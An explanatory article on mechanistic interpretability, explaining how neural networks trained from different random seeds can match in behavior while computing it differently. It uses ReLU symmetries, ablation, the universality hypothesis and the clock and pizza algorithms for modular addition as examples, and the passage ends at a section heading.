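# Different internal mechanisms for the same behavior across training runs and seeds

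## How two models can behave alike and work differently

Two neural networks can give the same answers to the same inputs but compute them in different ways, even when their training used the same code and data and differed only in the random seed. This matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what procedure a network carries out by studying its internal numbers. Analyzing even one network this way takes a lot of work, and researchers would like their findings to hold for other networks too.

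### Training runs and seeds

A neural network turns input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or codes for words, into output numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. In the examples below, that function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(5) = 5 and ReLU(−5) = 0. A neuron's output for a given input is its activation. Hidden layers are the ones between the input and the output. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, also contain attention heads, which carry information from one word's position to another. The network's final output is a score for each possible answer, called a logit, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. Only the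 differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Training starts from random weights. The program feeds in examples, computes a loss (a number measuring how far the outputs are from the desired ones), adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. A training run is this whole process, from the starting weights to the final ones. The seed is a number that determines the run's random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing the seed produces a different network, while repeating a run with the same seed produces the same network, apart from small hardware effects.

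*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the seed alone changes small language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. It trained nine new copies of each model, which made ten seeds per size with the originals. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, and only two of the fifty runs, both at the largest size, fell clearly outside the usual range. The seeds agreed much less on individual answers, so models with equal scores can make different mistakes. On Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, two seeds of the same model scored about 0.5 from fairly early in training to the end.

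Two networks can have closely matched accuracy and still differ in their answers and internal representations. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared pairs of networks that had different training histories and then went through the same further training. When their accuracies matched by the paper's criterion, the two networks in a pair still disagreed on about 3 percent of inputs, and their hidden layers remained measurably different. The strength of a claim that two models show "the same behavior" therefore depends on the range of inputs tested and the standard of agreement used.

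Training doesn't determine a model's internal mechanism as well as its behavior, because the loss depends on the outputs. Training changes the hidden layers, but only in ways that improve the output. Two sets of weights that produce the same outputs on the training data get the same loss, however different their internal mechanisms are. Many runs add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which rules out some mechanisms, but many different ones have equally small weights.

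Schiffman (2026) writes in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, "Training selects for behavior, not circuitry". Schiffman trained three small transformers from different seeds to predict the next symbol of a four-state Markov chain, a random process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. All three came close to the best possible accuracy. Their weights had a cosine similarity near zero, about what two unrelated lists of random numbers would give. By itself, this is very weak evidence that the models use different mechanisms, because listing the same neurons in a different order can lower the similarity just as much.

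### Three kinds of difference

Suppose a network with two hidden neurons computes 3·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x + 4). Swapping the order of the neurons, along with their weights, gives 2·ReLU(x + 4) + 3·ReLU(x − 1). The list of output weights changes from (3, 2) to (2, 3), so a program that compares the two lists entry by entry will report a difference. But both versions do the same multiplications and additions, and their outputs are equal for every x.

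Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey many ways to change a network's weights without changing its function. The simplest is to reorder the neurons in a layer. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts n! orders for a layer of n neurons, which comes to 3,628,800 for ten neurons. ReLU networks also permit rescaling. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. Attention heads can also be reordered within their layer. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that there is no reason to expect the first head of layer 3 to do the same job in two models, even with the same architecture and data. Anyone comparing two runs therefore has to work out first which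 parts correspond. A mechanism is the parts of a network and the operations by which they turn inputs into a given behavior, so only relabeling the parts does not create a different mechanism.

Things get more interesting when the operations themselves differ. The absolute value |x|, which drops the minus sign from a number, has at least two constructions out of ReLU:

- |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)
- |x| = 2·ReLU(x) − x

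The formula with two ReLUs, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), uses one neuron for positive inputs and another for negative inputs, so at most one is active at a time. The formula with one ReLU, 2ReLU(x) − x, passes −x directly to the output and adds 2x when x is positive. For x = −3, both sums are 0 + 3. For x = 3, the first is 3 + 0 and the second is 6 − 3. The two formulas give the same output for every input because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

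Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, uses that identity to build a pair of networks with two inputs and three hidden neurons each:

- ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6
- ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

Each neuron in one network is the mirror image of a neuron in the other, and the different constants keep the networks' outputs equal. When x₁ = x₂ = 0, both networks output −6, but all three neurons are inactive in the network with the constant −6 and active in the one with −10. A researcher who recorded activations on that input would see opposite patterns in the two networks, even though their outputs are indistinguishable.

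Two networks can also behave alike when their layouts differ more. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) construct a recurrent network, in which signals loop back, and a chain, in which they only move forward. At a chosen delay after the input, the two networks have the same output probabilities, so setting the input and reading the output at that delay can't distinguish them, however many trials are run. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. He, Wu and colleagues also prove that, for any chosen delay, every recurrent network has a forward-only counterpart with the same output probabilities at that delay.

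Two trained networks that work differently seem to compute exactly the same function only in special cases, at least when they have one hidden layer. Ramakrishnan proves that, beyond the more obvious symmetries, the ReLU identity is the only way for two such networks to compute the same function. He also proves that every setting of the weights has another arbitrarily close to it whose only equivalents are its own reorderings and rescalings. So when two real networks agree on a test, it is more likely that they agree only approximately, or only on the inputs someone has checked.

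That last possibility does not require a ReLU. The functions y = x and y = |x| are equal for every x ≥ 0. If all the training and test data lie in that range, the two functions get identical scores. At x = −3, however, the first gives −3 and the second gives 3.

Real data often leave gaps like this, and they can be harder to spot than the negative numbers. Suppose one corner pixel is black in every training picture. The weights attached to that pixel then multiply zero in every example, so they can take any value without effect. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) states more generally that any change to the input weights along directions the data never use preserves the network's function on those data. The function is not preserved on a picture with a white corner, which would be an out-of-distribution input, one of a kind absent from the training data or very rare in it.

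A network can move from one such solution to another during training. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argue that their small networks first form circuits that memorize the answers in the training set and later form circuits that compute the answers by a general rule. Both kinds of circuit fit the training set, but the researchers could easily test for the difference because they had held back part of a finite table of questions. Such a test is harder to devise for a language model, because nobody has a complete table of the questions it could be asked.

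### Features, circuits and ablation

Comparing the internals of two models requires terms for what they contain. A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes in its activations. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of curve detectors, neurons in image networks that each respond to a curved edge at a particular angle. A family of them covers every angle. Features often correspond to single neurons, but a feature can also be a direction, meaning a weighted combination of several neurons. One neuron can also respond to unrelated things. *Zoom In* describes one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

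A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behavior. For example, a car detector in one image network draws on window features in the upper part of its field of view and wheel features in the lower part, and the weights connecting those features to the detector show this arrangement.

Researchers check such a claim by ablation, which means removing or blanking a component to see whether the behavior depends on it. For example, both networks for |x| contain a neuron that computes ReLU(x), and both output 3 when x is 3. If that neuron is blanked, the network with two ReLUs outputs 0, while the network with one ReLU outputs −3. At x = −3, the same ablation changes neither output. Ablation can therefore distinguish networks that behave the same when intact, but only if they are tested on the right inputs. Schiffman uses ablation to test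 both necessity and sufficiency. A part of the network is necessary if removing it drops performance to about chance, and sufficient if performance survives when only that part remains.

Ablation can also mislead. *Not all solutions are created equal* describes duplicating a neuron in a network and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. The network still computes the same function, but ablating one copy removes only half of the original neuron's effect. Whether the copy counts as a second mechanism depends on how finely one describes mechanisms.

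He et al. used a gentler variant of ablation to count how many components a behavior needs. They replaced the activations of a chosen set of components with those from a different input and checked whether the answer changed to match that input. They define the circuit as the smallest set that produces this change often enough. They tested 30 recurrent networks that track whether a string of zeros and ones has so far contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were 100 percent accurate, but with the required success rate set at 90 percent, ten needed two hidden units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

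They then tested six language models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on indirect-object identification, a task that involves continuing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Accuracy ranged from 98.9 to 99.8 percent. GPT-2 small itself needed three attention heads, while the other five models, which differed from one another only in seed, each needed two. When the threshold was 95 percent, some of those five needed two heads and others needed three.

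This is direct evidence that the seed can change the circuit while accuracy hardly changes, but the size of the effect is less certain. The head count depends on a threshold, so it can jump when the underlying quantity has barely moved. In one of the language models, the count went from two to three and back during the second half of a single training run. Some of the difference between a two-head model and a three-head model may come from this threshold effect. The count also doesn't show whether the heads do the same job.

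### Dispositions and their causal bases

Much of the interest in a model's internals concerns what the model would do in situations no one has tried. Philosophers call this kind of property a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. For example, salt is soluble because it tends to dissolve in water. An object can have a disposition without ever displaying it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions. A glass is fragile even if it sits safely in a cupboard for a century.

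The causal basis of a disposition is the set of internal properties that produce the response when the conditions hold. A neural network's dispositions almost certainly all have a causal basis, because its responses all come from its weights and operations, although *The Ontology of Pure Dispositions* (Bauer, 2010) argues that some dispositions have none.

Different objects can have the same disposition on different bases. Table salt and sugar both dissolve in water, but salt dissolves because water pulls apart its lattice of charged particles, while sugar dissolves because water surrounds its neutral molecules one by one. Philosophers call this multiple realization, and Paterson (2021), in *Dispositions and Token Identity*, treats it as the persistent problem for the view that a disposition is the same thing as its basis.

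The two toy networks for |x| have the same input–output dispositions but different causal bases. The functions y = x and y = |x| have different dispositions, which a test on positive numbers cannot reveal. This distinction matters in practice for safety. Two chat models may both refuse every harmful request in a test set, and the results don't show whether the models differ only in causal basis or in disposition. If they differ only in basis, both will go on refusing, but a tool that reads or edits the refusal circuit of one may fail on the other. If they differ in disposition, one of them may comply with a request that was not in the test set.

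### The universality hypothesis

One hopeful assumption is that repeated training tends to find the same solution. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) made one of the first systematic attempts to check this in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights and reached accuracies between 58.65 and 58.84 percent. For each neuron in one network, they then looked for the neuron in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over the same images.

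Many neurons had an almost perfect counterpart in the other network, but some had none. The share of neurons without a partner correlated above 0.5 was 17 percent in the first layer, 37 percent in the second, 63 percent in the third, 92 percent in the fourth and 75 percent in the fifth. Part of the mismatch arose because the networks divided similar features among their neurons differently. For example, one network might use six neurons to represent human faces and the other five. Li and colleagues could predict a first-layer neuron fairly well from about five neurons of the other network, and a second-layer neuron from two or three. This approach worked badly in the deeper layers, for reasons they did not fully understand. They concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only sometimes.

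Olah and colleagues extended the idea to circuits. Their universality hypothesis is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They pointed out that correlation is not enough to show this, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would correlate strongly without being the same feature. A proper demonstration would find the same features across several layers of several models, and then the same pattern of weights between those features. They had not done that. They had found a couple of simple features, including curve detectors, in several well-known image networks, and they called this evidence "anecdotal".

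Chughtai and colleagues later split the universality hypothesis into a strong and a weak version. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in a similar way. Weak universality holds that models share common principles, or a common family of circuits, but that the features and circuits each model uses to implement them are partly arbitrary.

Much research strategy depends on which of these is right. If strong universality holds, researchers can study small models and apply the results to the large ones that people use. Olah and colleagues imagined a periodic table of visual features that researchers would fill in once and then consult for each new network. If universality fails, a mechanism found in one model may be absent from the next, even the next version of the same product. Olah and colleagues thought the study of circuits could continue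 in that case, but researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stop changing so often. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that effort should then go into automated methods that can interpret each large model directly. Trott argues that changing the seed is the mildest test of universality available, since everything else about the models stays the same. A finding that does not hold across seeds is unlikely to hold across architectures or datasets.

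Researchers who have made such comparisons have come to three views. Some hold that training runs on the same task can produce different algorithms, such as the "clock" and "pizza" procedures they find in networks for modular addition. Others hold that these networks all learn one algorithm, and that "clock" and "pizza" are forms of it. Still others hold that some properties of a mechanism, such as its general method, recur from run to run, while others, such as the particular features it uses, do not.

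## The view that training runs learn different algorithms

The best-known evidence for this view comes from modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a small transformer did this task by adding angles around a circle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) later trained similar transformers and reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some used a different procedure. They named the first procedure the clock and the second the pizza.

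### Modular addition

Adding two numbers modulo p means adding them as usual and keeping the remainder after division by p. On a clock face, p is 12, so 8 + 6 makes 14, which leaves a remainder of 2. Nanda and colleagues used p = 113, and Zhong and colleagues used p = 59. The network receives two numbers, a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and outputs a logit for every possible answer c. Its answer is the c with the highest logit.

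With p = 59 there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 questions, so researchers can test a network on all of them. Two networks have the same behavior if they give the same answer to every question. Zhong and colleagues trained on 80 percent of the questions and kept only the runs that answered all of the other 20 percent correctly, as most did. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30 percent. Their networks memorized those questions early but began to answer the rest correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay that researchers call grokking.

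The network's design contains no information about the order of the numbers, such as that 7 comes after 6. Each number starts as an arbitrary symbol with its own embedding, a list of random values (128 of them in the standard version of both studies), and training adjusts these values along with the other weights. After training, the embeddings often form circles when plotted along two well-chosen directions, with the numbers arranged like the hours on a clock.

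The numbers can go around the circle in different orders. A circle's frequency, k, is the number of places around it from each number to the next. With twelve numbers and k = 1, the circle is an ordinary dial with 30° between neighbors. With k = 5, the number 1 is at 150°, 2 is at 300°, and 3 is at 450°, which is the same as 90°. With p numbers, the number t is at the angle wt, where w = 360° × k/p, and its coordinates are cos(wt) and sin(wt). Most of these networks have several circles, each with its own frequency.

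### The clock

The clock algorithm has three steps:

1. Place a and b on the circle, at the angles wa and wb.
2. Add the two angles to get w(a + b).
3. Give each candidate answer c a logit that is higher the closer its own angle, wc, is to that total.

On an ordinary clock dial, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The angles add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°. The number at 60° is 2, so 8 + 6 gives 2.

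The logit for each c is cos(w(a + b − c)). A cosine is largest, at 1, when the angle is zero, so the right answer, 2, gets a logit of 1. Its neighbors 1 and 3 are 30° off and get 0.87. The number 8, directly opposite 2 on the dial, gets −1.

The network works with coordinates and has no direct access to angles, so it has to add them through two identities from trigonometry:

- cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
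- sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The coordinates of 8 are (−0.5, −0.87) and the coordinates of 6 are (−1, 0). Putting them into the identities gives (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°. A third identity then turns this point into logits: cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc). A network can easily do this last step because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are the same for every question and can be fixed weights.

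Adding the angles is harder, because it means multiplying a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. Layers of weights and ReLUs add up their inputs and can only approximate a product. An attention head can multiply more directly, because it computes a weight for each input and multiplies the input by it. In the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, two of the four heads did roughly this, each for a single frequency.

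When p is large, one circle is not enough to separate the right answer clearly from every wrong one. At frequency 14 with p = 113, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets a logit of 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1, because it lies 8 × 14 = 112 places around the circle from the right answer, one short of a full turn. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.99. The network adds up the logits from all its circles, and only the right answer gets 1 on every circle.

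The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of five cosines, one per frequency, accounted for 95 percent of the variation in its logits. Replacing the logits with this sum lowered the loss, which suggests that the remaining 5 percent was mostly noise. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

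The clock formula is still an idealization. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, measured how far the same network departs from exact multiplication. If the network multiplied exactly, moving one input around a tiny circle would move the output around a tiny circle too. Instead, the output followed an ellipse, typically 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as wide, depending on the frequency. Six separate training runs showed similar distortion at most frequencies. The moved inputs have values that no real question has, and the network answered all 12,769 real questions correctly. The clock formula therefore describes the network well on its actual inputs, but it describes the full function defined by the weights less accurately.

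### The pizza

Zhong and colleagues began with two networks. Model B is a standard one-layer transformer. Model A is the same except that its attention is constant, giving both numbers the same weight for every question, so its attention can't multiply anything. Model A still reached 100 percent accuracy, and its embeddings formed circles as Model B's did.

The pizza algorithm starts in the same way as the clock but doesn't add the angles:

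1. Place a and b on the circle.
2. Take the midpoint between them, which usually falls inside the circle.
3. Double the midpoint's angle.
4. Give each c a logit that is higher the closer its angle is to the doubled angle, and scale all the logits by the midpoint's distance from the center.

For 8 + 6, the midpoint between the points at 240° and 180° lies at 210°, 0.866 of the radius from the circle's center. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is the same angle as 60°, so the answer is again 2.

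The angle is doubled because pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the center. For example, 1 + 1 is also 2, but its midpoint is at 30°, directly across from 210°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on one straight line through the center. The region closest to that line is a pair of thin opposite wedges, so each answer corresponds to two facing slices of a pizza. Doubling the angle merges the two slices, since 2 × 30° and 2 × 210° are the same direction.

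In coordinates, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)].

The part in brackets is a direction, at half the angle the clock would compute. The factor in front is the midpoint's distance from the center, apart from its sign. After the doubling, the logit for c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the clock's logit multiplied by the distance. For 8 + 6, the correct answer, 2, gets a logit of 0.87 instead of 1, its neighbors get 0.75 instead of 0.87, and 8 gets −0.87 instead of −1. The correct answer still has the highest logit, but by a smaller margin.

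ReLUs can approximately double an angle, although this sounds as hard as multiplying. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and a similar expression, with t turned by 45°, is close to sin 2t. ReLUs can easily compute absolute values, as the toy networks for |x| showed. For the midpoint at 210°, these approximations give a direction of 62.6° instead of 60°, which is close enough when the answers are 30° apart. Real networks are more accurate. Zhong and colleagues analyzed the weights of one attention-free network and found 44 neurons for a single circle, whose weighted sum closely followed a cosine of the doubled angle.

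*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) places the difference between the clock and the pizza in the ReLU layer, which multiplies its inputs together in the clock and doubles an angle in the pizza. Zhong and colleagues attribute the clock's multiplication more to attention. On either account, the network performs different operations in the two procedures, which is the main reason for calling them different algorithms.

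### Opposite pairs

The pizza algorithm fails on some inputs that the clock algorithm handles. On an ordinary dial, 1 is at 30° and 7 is at 210°, so their midpoint is the center of the circle. Every answer then gets a logit of zero, and the algorithm's output doesn't distinguish the right answer from the others. The same happens with 2 and 8 and with 3 and 9, even though the three sums are different. The clock algorithm adds 30° and 210° to get 240°, which is the position of 8.

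If p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, though some come close. Zhong and colleagues found that Model A mainly used circles with the frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers that are 26 apart are nearly opposite on the frequency 17 circle, where their midpoint is only 0.03 from the center. On the frequency 3 and 44 circles, their midpoints are 0.53 and 0.34 from the center. The network adds up the logits from the circles, so the frequency 17 circle contributes almost nothing for this pair and the output depends mostly on the other two.

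This predicts that Model A should do badly when it has only one circle, particularly on certain questions. To test this, Zhong and colleagues deleted everything from the embeddings except one circle. Accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, and it was zero for certain values of a − b. With three circles left, accuracy was 91.4 percent by one of their counts and 99.7 percent by another. Model B reached 100 percent with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on a − b when they isolated its circles.

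When p is even, as on a real clock, extra circles help only if they have the right frequencies. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on every circle with an odd frequency. At frequency 2, both are at 60°, so their midpoint is as far from the center as possible. Zhong and colleagues call a circle with twice the frequency of another an accompanying pizza. The network takes the direction opposite the midpoint on this circle and compares it with the answers on the original circle. The direction opposite 60° is 240°, which is the position of 8, the correct sum of 1 and 7. The same rule would also give 8 for 1 + 1, so the accompanying circle must have less weight than the original one.

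Model A had an accompanying circle for each of its three main circles, even though 59 is odd. Removing all three accompanying circles at the end of training lowered accuracy only from 100 to 99.7 percent. In a similar network examined after 600 passes through the data, removing one accompanying circle lowered accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 percent. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the accompanying circles form early to handle the opposite pairs, and that weight decay later shrinks them.

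### Measuring the difference

Since Models A and B give the same answers, Zhong and colleagues looked for quantities that differ between the two formulas. One of these, which they called gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to tiny changes in the embedding of a with how it responds to the same changes in the embedding of b. In the pizza algorithm, only the average of the two embeddings matters, so changing either one has the same effect. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing a's embedding depends on b's embedding, just as raising x by 0.1 in the product xy adds 0.1 × y. Zhong and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of responses and averaged it over 100 random combinations of a, b and c. Model A scored 99.37 percent and Model B scored 33.36 percent.

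Model A's score is good evidence that it doesn't use the clock algorithm, but the score is partly a result of the architecture. With constant attention, the rest of the network receives the two embeddings almost entirely as a sum, so the responses would be nearly symmetric whatever procedure Model A had learned, including one that nobody has described.

The other measure, distance irrelevance, uses only the logit of the correct answer. The clock formula gives this logit the same value on every question, while the pizza formula makes it depend on how far apart a and b are. The measure is the standard deviation of the correct logits among questions with the same a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation across all questions. A score of 0 means that a − b fully determines the logit, and a score near 1 means that it has almost no influence. Model A scored 0.17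 and Model B 0.85. Zhong and colleagues regard scores up to about 0.4 as typical of pizzas and higher ones as typical of clocks.

The most convincing evidence that Model A uses the pizza algorithm is how well the pizza formula fits its logits. With one circle isolated at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in all the logits, for right and wrong answers alike, while the clock formula explained about 75 percent. The clock formula fits this well because the two formulas share the factor cos(w(a + b − c)) and have a correlation of 0.90 with each other. Even in a model that followed the pizza formula exactly, the clock formula would explain about 80 percent of the variation.

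Model B fits its formula less closely. When Zhong and colleagues isolated each of its circles, the correct logits were independent of a − b, as the clock formula predicts, but they also depended on a + b, which the formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the final step, turning the summed angle into logits, becomes imprecise when only one circle is left.

### Attention, width and depth

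Zhong and colleagues then asked what determines which algorithm a network learns. They defined an attention rate, α, that sets the weighting between constant attention, as in Model A (α = 0), and ordinary attention, as in Model B (α = 1). They trained many one-layer transformers with rates chosen at random between 0 and 1. Networks with low rates learned the pizza algorithm and those with high rates learned the clock algorithm, with a clear transition between them.

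When the researchers also varied the width from 32 to 512, wider networks needed a higher attention rate before the clock replaced the pizza. They suggest that extra width strengthens the ordinary layers more than it strengthens attention, because each head still assigns just one number to each input. If so, a wide enough network should be able to learn a pizza even with full attention. At a width of 1024, they got one "after several tries", with a gradient symmetricity of 99.5 percent and a distance irrelevance of 0.156.

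Both algorithms and the transition still appeared when a smoother function replaced ReLU, when the first and second numbers had separate embeddings, and when the input included an equals sign. However, the way the two embeddings were combined had a large effect in networks with no attention and one hidden layer. Networks that received the embeddings side by side had much higher distance irrelevance than those that received their sum, and were less likely to have embeddings that formed circles.

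Some networks near the transition may be hybrids, in which some circles use the clock algorithm and others the pizza algorithm. The algorithm can also change within a run. In one network with full attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then gradually faded. Researchers could therefore reach different conclusions about that network depending on when in training they analyzed it.

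These results leave out most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained, because they plotted only runs with circular embeddings to keep the comparison clean. They counted a network as circular if its first four principal components, the directions along which the embeddings vary most, matched pure waves with a score of at least 99.5 percent. Only 34.31 percent of the one-layer networks passed, as did 9.95 percent of those with two layers, 11.55 percent with three and 6.08 percent with four. In the networks that failed, some embeddings formed lines and others formed looping three-dimensional curves. Zhong and colleagues left the question of how these networks work to future research.

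A failed circularity test is weak evidence that a network uses a new algorithm. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) reproduced the looping curves by plotting a component from one circle against a component from another. When they paired components with the same frequency, they got circles. If the non-circular networks do use further algorithms, modular addition has many more than two solutions, which strengthens the case for this view.

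This explains the odd pictures better than the 34.31 percent, because the test scores each component separately and doesn't depend on how components are paired. But a single component that mixed two frequencies would lower the score. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) found that principal components match the underlying circles only loosely, and that searching for frequencies directly shows the circles more clearly. Some of the networks that failed the test may well be ordinary clocks or pizzas.

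### What the seed alone changes

Models A and B have different architectures, so comparing them does not show that a new seed can switch a network from one algorithm to the other. The attention-rate experiments don't show this either, because the runs differed in attention rate, and in some experiments width, as well as seed. Zhong and colleagues do say that changes in the starting weights can lead to a different algorithm. Their most direct evidence is probably the wide network that learned the pizza algorithm after several tries, since the seed must have made some difference there. But they do not say what the other tries produced, and those networks may have been non-circular rather than clocks.

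Nanda and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. They trained four more networks with the same architecture and settings as their main one and changed only the seed. By the same tests as before, all five networks used the clock algorithm, but they used different frequencies:

| Network | Main frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
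| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

No frequency appears in more than two of the five networks. In each of the four new networks, removing the network's own frequencies made its performance worse than random guessing, while removing all other frequencies improved it. Frequency 14, for example, is essential in the main network, but removing it from any of the other four would do no harm.

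The frequencies differ because of the random starting weights. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, proved this for individual neurons in a simplified two-layer network. Each neuron's weights initially contain a little of every frequency. The frequency with the largest initial share, and the best initial alignment between the neuron's input and output weights, grows exponentially faster than the rest until it is the only one left. In their main experiment, which had 512 neurons and p = 23, all 11 possible frequencies remained in the trained network, so the seed determined only which neurons got which frequency. The networks of Nanda and colleagues kept between three and five of 56 frequencies, so the seed also determined which ones the network used. Each frequency appears to have a nearly equal chance of being kept, since McCracken and colleagues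 found every frequency about equally often across 100,000 seeds.

Clocks with different frequencies also produce different logits. Two clocks can both give the right answer the highest score but differ in which wrong answers score nearly as high. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained to add modulo 31 with the same learning rule but different seeds produced logits with a correlation of only 0.446. Ideal clocks with no frequencies in common would have a correlation of zero, so 0.446 would be consistent with networks that share some frequencies. The similarity between their first hidden layers was 0.57, on a scale where 1 means identical apart from rotation and overall size.

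Some evidence suggests that the seed affects more than the frequencies. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of networks with ordinary attention and hundreds with constant attention, using fixed settings for each kind. They recalculated gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance for every network, using all combinations of a, b and c instead of a random 100. The networks with ordinary attention varied widely on both measures, and some were indistinguishable from networks with constant attention.

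One could read this as evidence that a single architecture learns clocks, pizzas and everything in between, depending on the seed. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude instead that the clock as originally described does not arise in practice and that both kinds of network use the same algorithm. On either reading, the architecture alone does not determine these scores, and one run's score predicts the next run's score poorly.

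For modular addition, the evidence that architecture can change the algorithm a network learns is much stronger than the evidence that the seed alone can. Sorting is a clearer example of a seed effect. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports two algorithms in networks that differed only in their starting weights.

### What this means for studying single networks

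Researchers had found familiar, sensible algorithms inside several small networks, which suggested that training might reliably rediscover them. Zhong and colleagues, writing partly in response to these encouraging results, conclude that such discoveries "are not inevitable", even on a task this simple. Someone who had studied only Model B could have described its clock correctly but wrongly assumed that similar transformers do modular addition in the same way. Model A, which differs from Model B only in its attention, would have been a counterexample.

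Zhong and colleagues therefore recommend studying the "algorithmic phase space", meaning the range of algorithms that a type of network can learn and the conditions under which each one appears. This requires measures that a computer can apply to hundreds of networks, because taking each one apart by hand would be too slow. Their first attempts, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, require researchers to know the candidate algorithms in advance, so researchers could use them to sort circular networks into clocks and pizzas but not to explain the non-circular ones. Zhong and colleagues list two open problems: discovering unfamiliar algorithms systematically, and separating several algorithms that run side by side in one network. They studied a single task and say that applying their methods to the complex models people use would take much more work.

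## The view that modular addition networks learn one algorithm

Two papers by overlapping teams argue that modular addition networks are more alike than the distinction between clocks and pizzas suggests. McCracken and colleagues accept that clocks and pizzas process each circle differently, but argue that both implement one general algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the two kinds of network do not even differ in their internal representations, and that the clock as Zhong and colleagues described it does not arise in practice. The general algorithm could describe the networks fairly even if some of them were clocks, so each claim needs its own evidence.

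### The exact theorem

The Chinese Remainder Theorem lets us split one large remainder problem into several smaller ones. For example, 8 + 11 modulo 15 is 4. Because 15 = 3 × 5, and 3 and 5 have no common factor other than 1, we can also get this answer from two smaller sums. Modulo 3, 8 and 11 are both 2, and 2 + 2 is 1. Modulo 5, they are 3 and 1, which add up to 4. The answer must therefore be a number from 0 to 14 that leaves 1 when divided by 3 (1, 4, 7, 10 or 13) and 4 when divided by 5 (4, 9 or 14). Only 4 is on both lists, and the theorem guarantees that there is always exactly one such number.

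Mathematicians call each of these lists a coset, and a circle can represent cosets. If p = 15 and the frequency is 5, each number is a third of a turn from the one before, so the fifteen numbers land on three points. All the numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 share a point. A circle with frequency 3 has five points and sorts the numbers by their remainder modulo 5. A network with these two circles could follow the exact theorem, because each circle would favor every answer in one coset, and only the right answer would be in both cosets.

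McCracken and colleagues expected to find this in networks trained on moduli that have factors. Those networks often used one frequency that matched a factor, but their other frequencies did not, and the neurons for both kinds of frequency looked alike. The exact theorem also can't explain how networks learn prime moduli, such as 59 and 113. The researchers therefore looked for a looser procedure that doesn't need factors.

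### Simple neurons and approximate cosets

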